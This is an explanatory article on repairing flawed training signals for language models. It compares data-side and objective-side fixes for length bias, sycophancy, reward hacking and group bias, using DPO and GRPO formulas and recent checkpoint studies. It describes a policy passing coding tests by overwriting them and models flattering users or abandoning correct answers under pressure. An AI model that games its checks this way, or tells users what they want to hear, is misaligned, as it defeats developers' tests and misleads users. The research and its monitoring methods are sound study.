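# Fixing flaws in a training signal by changing the data or changing the objective

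## What a training signal is and the two places to repair it

A training signal is the information an AI model receives during training about which of its outputs are better. It can be example answers, labels that record which of two answers a person preferred, numerical scores, or test results. These signals are often partly wrong. For example, people who compare chatbot answers tend to prefer the longer one even when the extra length adds nothing, so a model trained on their choices learns to pad its answers. A developer could fix this in the data by adding pairs of answers in which the shorter one is marked as better. Or the developer could keep the data and change the objective, which is the formula that training maximizes or minimizes. The new objective could subtract a penalty from an answer's score for each extra hundred words.

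The same two options exist for many other flaws. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) divide existing methods into those that reshape the training objective and those that modify the training examples. They regard the two as complementary, because modified examples work with whatever objective a developer already uses. They also explain that simply collecting more data does not help, because new comparisons from the same source will have the same bias, such as long answers winning too often.

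### The stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" This example comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, which are together called post-training.

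Supervised fine-tuning comes first. The model still predicts the next token, but now trains on questions paired with good answers, so it learns to answer. Preference training then uses comparisons between whole answers, which, unlike example answers, also show the model what to avoid. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model being trained, usually called the policy, writes its own answers. Each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer, such as a set of tests for computer code, or from a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to score answers.

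Real recipes contain more steps. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, further training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, a stage on long documents, and then supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. For the larger model, training through the long-document stage took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. A developer who finds a flaw in the preference labels can therefore redo the later stages without repeating the longer early ones. Some newer models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K3, follow a different plan, which Lambert also describes, in which developers train a separate specialist for each domain and then train one final model to match the specialists.

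### From preferences to a loss

To learn from comparisons, a model needs a formula that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ the answer that lost, and $r(x,y)$ the score of answer $y$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the margin. The chance that the rater picks $y_w$ is 50 percent at a margin of 0, about 73 percent at a margin of 1, and about 88 percent at a margin of 2.

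A reward model learns its scores by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the signal. For each pair, the loss is $-\log\sigma$ of the margin, the preferred answer's score minus the other's, so the loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher. The formula doesn't include quality, so if the longer answer won in most pairs, scores that rise with length will reduce the loss, whatever the raters had in mind. Length is then a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label even though the developer never wanted the label to measure it.

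Reinforcement learning against such a reward model usually maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and over the policy's answers. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the model after supervised fine-tuning. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, here the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes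 this divergence.

The KL term is used because a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on. The term discourages all drift, including drift that improves the answers, and does not single out padding or flattery. Most practitioners call it the KL penalty, but it is more precisely a regularizer, a term that discourages a whole class of solutions without first detecting a flaw in a particular answer.

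Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that expression for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a quantity that depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so this extra quantity cancels in the margin. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

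$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the policy's probability of answer $y$ divided by the reference model's. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the labelled pairs, and $\beta$ again controls how closely the policy stays to the reference model. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, with both measured against the reference model. DPO has the same weakness as the Bradley-Terry loss, since a policy can widen the margin through length as well as quality. DPO also narrows the developer's choices a little, because it has no explicit reward to subtract a penalty from, so a change to the objective has to go into the loss itself.

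For reinforcement learning, many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each answer receives an advantage:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}r_g$$

The advantage $A_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ minus the group's mean reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The original version also divides $A_i$ by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and puts the KL term directly into the loss.

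Suppose a policy writes four programs for one task, and each program receives a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 otherwise. One program solves the task, one passes by overwriting the tests, and two fail. The mean reward is 0.5. Subtracting it gives both passing programs an advantage of +0.5, so training reinforces them equally. If all four programs had overwritten the tests, every advantage would be zero, and the group would not push the policy towards or away from cheating.

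### Four kinds of flaw

Group bias is worse performance for some groups of people or cases than for others. It often arises because the loss is an average over examples. If 2 percent of the recordings in a speech dataset come from speakers with a certain accent, those recordings make up 2 percent of the average, so a model can perform badly on them with little increase in its loss. Group bias also arises when a model learns a shortcut that works for the majority but fails for the minority.

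Length and style bias is a preference for longer answers, or for features such as lists and bold type, beyond their value to the reader. Lambert says verbosity and formatting habits are among the easier biases to detect and reduce in training. That seems right, since a program can count words and bullet points.

Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice, is harder to repair. A user who shows a chatbot a weak business plan may rate praise above criticism, and nobody can tell from the label alone whether the user preferred the praise because it was true. Lambert thinks the problem lies partly in people themselves, and outside the criteria a developer would think to give raters. He also mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since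 a second person has less of a stake in hearing agreement.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, describe reward hacking as exploiting flaws in a training environment to get high reward without fulfilling the human intent behind it. This definition distinguishes the proxy reward, which the model trains on, from the true reward, which is what the developer wanted. In the example of the four programs, the test result is the proxy and a working program is the true aim. Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. A model that hacks its reward may score well on new prompts too, because its score no longer depends on doing the task.

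These categories overlap. A policy that pads its answers to raise its score from a reward model is hacking its reward, and Wong and colleagues treat sycophancy in medical chat as a reward hack. But developers can name length and sycophancy in advance, and each has its own remedies, so it is convenient to reserve "reward hacking" mainly for cheating that a policy learns during reinforcement learning.

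### Sorting the remedies

A data-side remedy changes the examples the model learns from, or their labels, but not the loss or reward formulas. The simplest is filtering, which means removing flawed examples from a fixed dataset before training. A developer can also add matched pairs, which are two answers that differ only in one chosen property. If that property is a spurious feature and the two answers are labeled equally good, the pair is a tie, and training on it acts much like a penalty on the feature. The Olmo 3 developers, for example, adjusted the lengths of answers in their preference data to encourage concise replies.

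An objective-side remedy changes the loss or the reward formula and leaves the examples alone. Its plainest form is a penalty, an amount subtracted when an answer has an unwanted property:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,h(x,y)$$

The original reward is $r$, the corrected reward is $r'$, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. The indicator $h$ is 1 if a monitor flags the answer and 0 otherwise. A monitor detects unwanted samples. It may be a fixed rule, another language model, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of penalty terms, one for each behaviour on a list that changes during training.

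| Flaw | Data-side remedies | Objective-side remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Group bias | More examples from the rare group, or fewer from the common one | A larger weight in the loss for the rare group |
| Length and style bias | Matched pairs and ties | A regularizer against scores that track length |
| Sycophancy | Counter-examples in which the better answer contradicts the user | A penalty on answers that a monitor flags as sycophantic |
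| Reward hacking | Filtering before training, or dropping flagged samples during it | A penalty on samples that a monitor flags as cheating |

Sometimes the flaw is in the formula, and the natural repair is to change the objective. GRPO in its original form divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length. If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, each token in the longer answer is penalized a tenth as much. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes removing this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and calls the result Dr. GRPO.

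### Borderline cases

Weighting examples is a change to the objective, because the weight is a factor in the loss and the dataset stays the same. It resembles a change to the data because multiplying an example's loss by three has the same effect in expectation as drawing that example three times as often. Some losses already contain weights. Rafailov and colleagues show that in DPO, the size of each pair's update depends on how wrongly the model currently ranks the two answers.

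Screening means dropping flagged samples from the update during reinforcement learning. Wong and colleagues describe a version that excludes these samples from both the advantage calculation and the loss. Screening is data-side because it changes which samples the policy learns from and leaves the reward formula alone. The same monitor can drive either screening or a penalty, but the two affect the policy differently. Among the four programs above, screening out the cheat leaves rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The honest program's advantage rises to about +0.67, the two failures get about −0.33, and the cheat has no effect. With a penalty of 1, the cheat stays in the group with a reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.25, so training makes it less likely.

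When a developer retrains a reward model on new pairs, the reward model gets new data under the same loss, and the policy gets a new objective because its reward now comes from a different scorer. Retraining counts as a data-side repair here because the developer directly changes the pairs. *DeepSeekMath* includes a routine version, in which the reward model keeps learning from the policy's latest answers mixed with 10 percent older data. Baldo and colleagues consider a targeted version, with new training on the behaviours their monitor had found.

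The last case is a change to the training prompt. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction that requests or justifies the unwanted behaviour, such as a statement that code need only pass the tests. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as giving the training data a new context, so that the model learns a different association between prompts and behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gives a simple mathematical account of why it might work, in which training moves a trait towards the level that the rewards or labels favour. That level does not depend on the prompt, so if the added instruction already brings out the trait, training has less left to change in the model. The technique is data-side because the prompt is part of the example, and the loss and rewards are unchanged. It is unusual among data-side fixes because the flawed answers stay in the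 training data with their high rewards, and the model learns them as replies to a request.

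## Finding where the flaw enters

Each remedy acts at one stage of training. Removing flattering answers from the preference data does not undo the effect of any flattering answers in the earlier fine-tuning data. Later training can suppress a habit the model has already learned, but the developer has to train against the habit rather than only clean the later data.

To locate a flaw, a developer can run the same test on the checkpoint saved after each stage, which shows when the behaviour grows. Scoring each dataset for the behaviour shows which data could have taught it. If a stage uses a reward, the developer can also collect answers to one prompt, some with the unwanted feature and some without, and compare their rewards. A reward model's scores are not comparable across prompts because it learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt.

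### Sycophancy in three open recipes

Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on preference training, often without testing earlier stages. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested every stage of three model families whose developers released the intermediate checkpoints: SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The developers also published the training data, except for the pre-training text behind Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1.

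The team used three benchmarks because sycophancy takes several forms. SycEval uses mathematical and medical questions and measures how often pressing the model towards a wrong answer turns a correct answer into an incorrect one. In the Perez test, users describe themselves and their opinions, then ask the model to choose between two positions. A model that ignored these details would side with the user about 50 percent of the time. ELEPHANT uses requests for advice, including posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It counts answers that comfort the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

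| Benchmark | Model | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
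| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned checkpoint already scored at least 92 percent as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase came after preference training, when Olmo 3 gained 11.7 points on the Perez test during its final stage of reinforcement learning.

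The 92 percent figure compares levels, which makes some changes look small. Tülu 3 gained 19.9 points on the Perez test between pre-training and the end of preference training, and 7.2 of those points, more than a third, came from preference training. The ELEPHANT averages also obscure some changes. On Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by other readers, Olmo 3's preference stage raised the share of answers that comforted the poster by 13.6 points. Even so, repairing only the preference data of these models would probably have left most of the behaviour in place.

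Yang and colleagues then asked which data might have taught it. They took 450 prompts from the Perez test and gave each one two endings, the letter of the answer that agreed with the user and the letter of the one that did not. At that letter they recorded the model's internal activity, the long list of numbers that one of its layers computes. The average difference between the two endings gave a "sycophancy direction" $\hat v$. Each training example $x$ then received the score

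$$s(x)=\big(\bar a(x)-\mu\big)\cdot\hat v$$

where $\bar a(x)$ is the model's average activity while it reads the example and $\mu$ is the average over all the sampled training data. A positive score means that the example activates the direction more than typical training data does.

On average, fine-tuning data scored higher than preference data in Tülu 3, lower in Olmo 3, and about the same in SmolLM3. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in fine-tuning as in preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were fine-tuning datasets.

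These scores are suggestive, but Yang and colleagues say they do not establish causes. The team tested whether the direction affects behaviour by adding it to the models' activity as they answered people with mistaken beliefs. On a 100-point scale, sycophancy rose by 26.5 points in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 in Olmo 3. This shows that the direction can change answers, but not that the high-scoring examples taught the models to be sycophantic. Many of those examples contained personas and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a friendly tone. A direct test would be to retrain the models without the high-scoring datasets.

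Average scores are also a poor guide to preference data, because a model in preference training learns from the contrast between two answers. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already gone through preference training, so some of the sycophancy in it may have started with that training.

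### When preference training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes sycophancy worse. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $p$ be the probability that the model agrees with it before preference training. In the exact solution that DPO starts from, training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to rescaling. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over its correcting answers. The new probability of agreement is $p'=pm_1/(pm_1+(1-p)m_0)$, and so

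$$p'-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Sycophancy therefore rises on this prompt exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If training is gentle, it is enough to check whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Under stronger training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make sycophancy rise even if corrections have the higher average.

The factor $p(1-p)$ limits the change when the model almost always agrees or almost never does. Suppose every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction, and $\beta$ is 1. A model that agreed 30 percent of the time before training will agree 54 percent of the time afterward. One that started at 1 percent will reach less than 3 percent, and one that started at 95 percent will reach 98 percent. This may partly explain why preference training left SmolLM3 at 91.8 on the Perez test, since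 earlier stages had already brought it close to the maximum score.

Shapira and colleagues also ran the same-prompt comparison. For each question containing a user's mistake, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. They then sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. The overall effect of optimization therefore depends on the mix of prompts, which is compatible with Yang's finding that sycophancy increased in only four of nine comparisons.

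The reward gap could come from raters who prefer agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for that preference in three human datasets. They took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. For false claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Because the preference varies this much between datasets, a developer has to audit the one it uses.

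A reward can also favour agreement without any human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, and the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views". They trained a small Llama model with GRPO on rubrics that stressed each of 20 values, and on opposite rubrics that played the value down. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the rubrics that stressed a value and 36.9 percent with the opposite rubrics. The team picked values that seemed likely to produce this effect, so the result shows that rubrics can cause sycophancy, but not how often they do.

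The strongest evidence against Yang's conclusion comes from Olmo 3 7B, one of the same models. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave it a thousand factual questions it could answer correctly, then told it in eleven ways that it might be wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time after fine-tuning and 32 percent after DPO.

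They traced most of the increase to how the developers built many of the preference pairs. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answers, and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected ones. The large model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35 percent, and swapping the labels produced 0.6 percent. Fine-tuning on only the preferred answers, without the rejected ones, produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

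The pairs themselves looked harmless. Only 4 percent of the dataset was multi-turn conversations, and a search found no example of a model caving in to a user. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, chosen because they resembled the behaviour, did not help. Blank and colleagues suggest drawing both answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, a change to the data that a developer would not find by searching for bad examples.

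*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) offers the best explanation for the conflicting results. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages and found two behaviours with different origins. The first is deference to a claim included in the prompt with the question. Every pre-trained model they tested already showed it, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. This deference may begin very early, since *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which it appeared within the first few billion tokens of Olmo 2's pre-training.

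The second behaviour is giving up an answer when the user objects. When users said only that they doubted the answer, the pre-trained models mostly kept it, but every later checkpoint gave it up more often than its pre-trained version did at the same level of confidence. The training stage responsible varied between models. In Tülu 3, the fine-tuned checkpoint gave up answers most often and DPO reduced the problem, whereas in Olmo 2 the problem grew at every stage.

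SycEval mixes the two behaviours, because half of its rebuttals come before the question and half come after the model's answer. Blank and colleagues measured only the effect of the second kind of rebuttal. That difference may explain why DPO added 20 points in their test of Olmo 3 and only 3.3 in Yang's.

Yao and colleagues also found a problem with counting changed answers. They measured a model's lead, which is how much more probable its own answer is than the user's suggestion on a logarithmic scale, and the push, which is how much the user's claim reduces that lead. A push of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by two to twenty, so a later checkpoint can change its answer less often even when the user's claim reduces its lead by just as much. This could explain some of the drop in SycEval scores after fine-tuning.

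So preference training can amplify sycophancy even where most of it came from earlier stages. Someone could test how well the two accounts fit by training a reward model on each of Yang's preference datasets, running the same-prompt comparison on the fine-tuned checkpoints, and checking whether it predicts the four increases. All the checkpoint studies above used fairly small models, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the stages' relative contributions could differ in larger ones.

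### A flaw in the formula

GRPO's division by answer length is a flaw that remains even when every example and label is correct. Leaving out the KL term and the limits on the size of each step, GRPO in its original form follows the gradient of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $y_{i,t}$ is its token at position $t$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

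Suppose two of four answers are right and two are wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If the wrong answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens, as in the earlier example, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. This weighting biases the policy toward longer answers when it is wrong and shorter ones when it is right.

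Both wrong answers correctly received a reward of 0, so there is no label to fix, and the formula would apply the same division to new problems. A developer could drop long answers during training, as the method GFPO does, but this doesn't change the formula. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) tried GFPO in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* and could not reproduce its reduction in length.

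Dr. GRPO, the correction from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, replaces $|y_i|$ with a constant and removes $s$. With a constant of 1,000, every token in both wrong answers has a weight of −0.0005, so the long answer's total weight is ten times the short one's. This follows from the mathematics of reinforcement learning, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

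Dividing by $s$ creates a separate bias towards questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. If half the answers in a group are right, $s$ is 0.5 and the division doubles every advantage. If 1 in 100 is right, $s$ is about 0.1 and the division multiplies every advantage by about ten. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact effect for large groups. The division makes GRPO maximize $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, where $p$ is now the share of right answers. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest near 0 and 1.

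The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists removing the KL term as a third part of Dr. GRPO. The reasoning is that a program that checks answers, unlike a reward model, does not become less accurate as the policy drifts.

The length bias can also enter through code. The formula for PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, does not divide by answer length, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined five open-source implementations and found that all five do. The paper suggests that programmers carried the habit over from pre-training, where every text block has the same length and the division is harmless. A developer looking for this flaw therefore has to read the loss function in the code as well as the published formula.

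Tests of the correction give mixed results. In the original experiment, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, kept producing longer answers after its reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO curbed that growth and made wrong answers much shorter on five benchmarks, with similar accuracy.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) points to dividing by the standard deviation, $s$, as another cause of long answers. In its experiments on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, this division made answers longer, and training reward stalled. The same growth in length occurred when training used only answers with negative advantages, but not when it used only those with positive advantages.

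Other work found smaller effects. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length bias matters little in GRPO, because the effects of right and wrong answers roughly cancel out, but matters more in a related algorithm called GSPO. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the variants on school mathematics using a 1-billion-parameter model. Two Dr. GRPO runs reached 52.9 and 54.4 percent accuracy, against 52.6 percent for standard GRPO, and the gains were about as large as the difference between the two runs. Those runs lasted only 80 steps, so they are weak evidence about longer training.

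The derivation and the shorter wrong answers therefore support the correction more than accuracy does. Removing the bias also doesn't guarantee answers of a good length. Nohara and colleagues used a loss that weights every token in a group equally, and compared runs with and without a length penalty. With Qwen3-4B-Base on a set of competition problems, the best penalized run scored 24.7 percent using about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the run without a penalty scored 19.5 percent using more than 12,000. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, however, the run without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalized run.

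## Repairing group bias by rebalancing data or reweighting the loss

Researchers have spent years trying to reduce group bias in the same classifiers both by changing the data and by changing the objective, so the two approaches can be compared directly. One standard test is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the background is a spurious feature. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photos show a waterbird on land.

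A smaller version with 200 photos makes the arithmetic easy:

| Group | Photos | Correct if the model uses only the background | Weight in a balanced loss | Photos kept by subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 95 | 95 | 0.53 | 5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Landbirds on land | 95 | 95 | 0.53 | 5 |
| Landbirds on water | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 190 photos, an average accuracy of 95 percent, but wrong on every photo in the two small groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and spurious feature. This classifier's worst-group accuracy is zero.

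### Resampling and reweighting

There are three simple ways to balance the groups. Subsampling throws away photos until every group is as small as the smallest. Balanced sampling keeps all the photos but draws from each group equally often, so photos from rare groups repeat. Reweighting draws photos as usual but scales up the loss on those from rare groups. The first two change the data and the third changes the objective.

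Balanced sampling and reweighting have the same expected gradient, the vector of slopes that determines how each training step changes the model. Let there be $n$ examples in $m$ groups, with $n_g$ examples in group $g$, and let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$. Balanced sampling picks a group with probability $1/m$ and then an example within it with probability $1/n_g$, so

$$\sum_{g}\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\nabla\ell_i\;=\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g}\sum_{i\in g}\frac{n}{m\,n_g}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

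The right-hand side is the expected gradient when every example is equally likely to be drawn and each example in group $g$ has weight $n/(m\,n_g)$. With 200 photos in four groups, that weight is 10 for the small groups and about 0.53 for the large ones, as in the table.

The two methods still differ in how noisy they make training. If each step uses one photo, a rare photo comes up once in 20 steps under reweighting and produces a step ten times the usual size, while under balanced sampling one comes up every second step and produces a step of the usual size. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, found that resampling does better in practice and attributed this to more stable training on small random batches. *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024) describes the same choice in training multilingual language models,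 where a developer can give Swahili text a larger weight or sample it more often. It reports that researchers have commonly treated the two as interchangeable.

### Why weights fade in large networks

A larger problem is that reweighting can lose much of its effect when a network is big enough to fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly changed how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relation between the weights and that number. Networks trained with different weights gave the same labels about as often as networks that differed only in their random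 starting point.

The logistic loss explains much of this. For a margin $z$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to $e^{-z}$ once $z$ is large. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-z}=e^{-(z-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 10 has the same effect as subtracting 2.3 from the margin. A network that already classifies everything correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its margins, and the shift of 2.3 matters less as they grow. In earlier theory for linear classifiers, training ends at the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. The points nearest that boundary determine its position, so weights and repeated copies don't move it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account for deep networks. Reward models use the same logistic loss on pairs of answers, so the argument also applies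 to them if they fit every pair.

Byrd and Lipton restored part of the effect of weighting with an L2 penalty on the squared size of the parameters, which stops the margins from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help. Stopping training early also preserves the effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With a weighted loss, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model of such a network, both losses lead to the same final solution, and the weights change only the order of learning.

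This matters for language models because fine-tuning is often short. Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 passes over the training data before the most extreme weights stopped affecting BERT, a language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four passes. A developer can measure training accuracy on the rare group, and if it is close to 100 percent, the weights will have little further effect.

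In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths on a reweighted loss to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photos. Fewer than 1 percent of the training images show blond men. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6 percent. As the networks got wider, their average error fell but their worst-group error rose above 60 percent.

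They suggest that large networks learn whichever solution requires memorizing the fewest examples. In the 200-photo example, suppose the bird's shape is unclear in 15 percent of photos. A network that uses shape has to memorize 30 exceptions, while one that uses the background has to memorize only the 10 rare photos. Reweighting the loss does not change those counts. After subsampling to 20 photos, using shape requires memorizing only 3 exceptions, while using the background still requires memorizing 10, so the network should learn shape instead. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset reached a worst-group error of 15.1 percent with about the same average error as the best small network, even though subsampling had removed more than 96 percent of the images.

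The useful distinction is therefore between removing common examples and emphasizing rare ones. Balanced sampling counts as a change to the data, but it keeps every common example in training, so its effect should fade in the same way as the effect of a weight in the loss.

### Group distributionally robust optimization

Fixed weights depend on how rare a group is, but a rare group can be easy and a common one hard. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) sets the weights from the losses instead. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the largest average loss in any group:

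$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta)$$

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues train it with a weight $q_g$ for each group. The weights start equal and always sum to 1. Each step then has four parts:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ and multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1 again.
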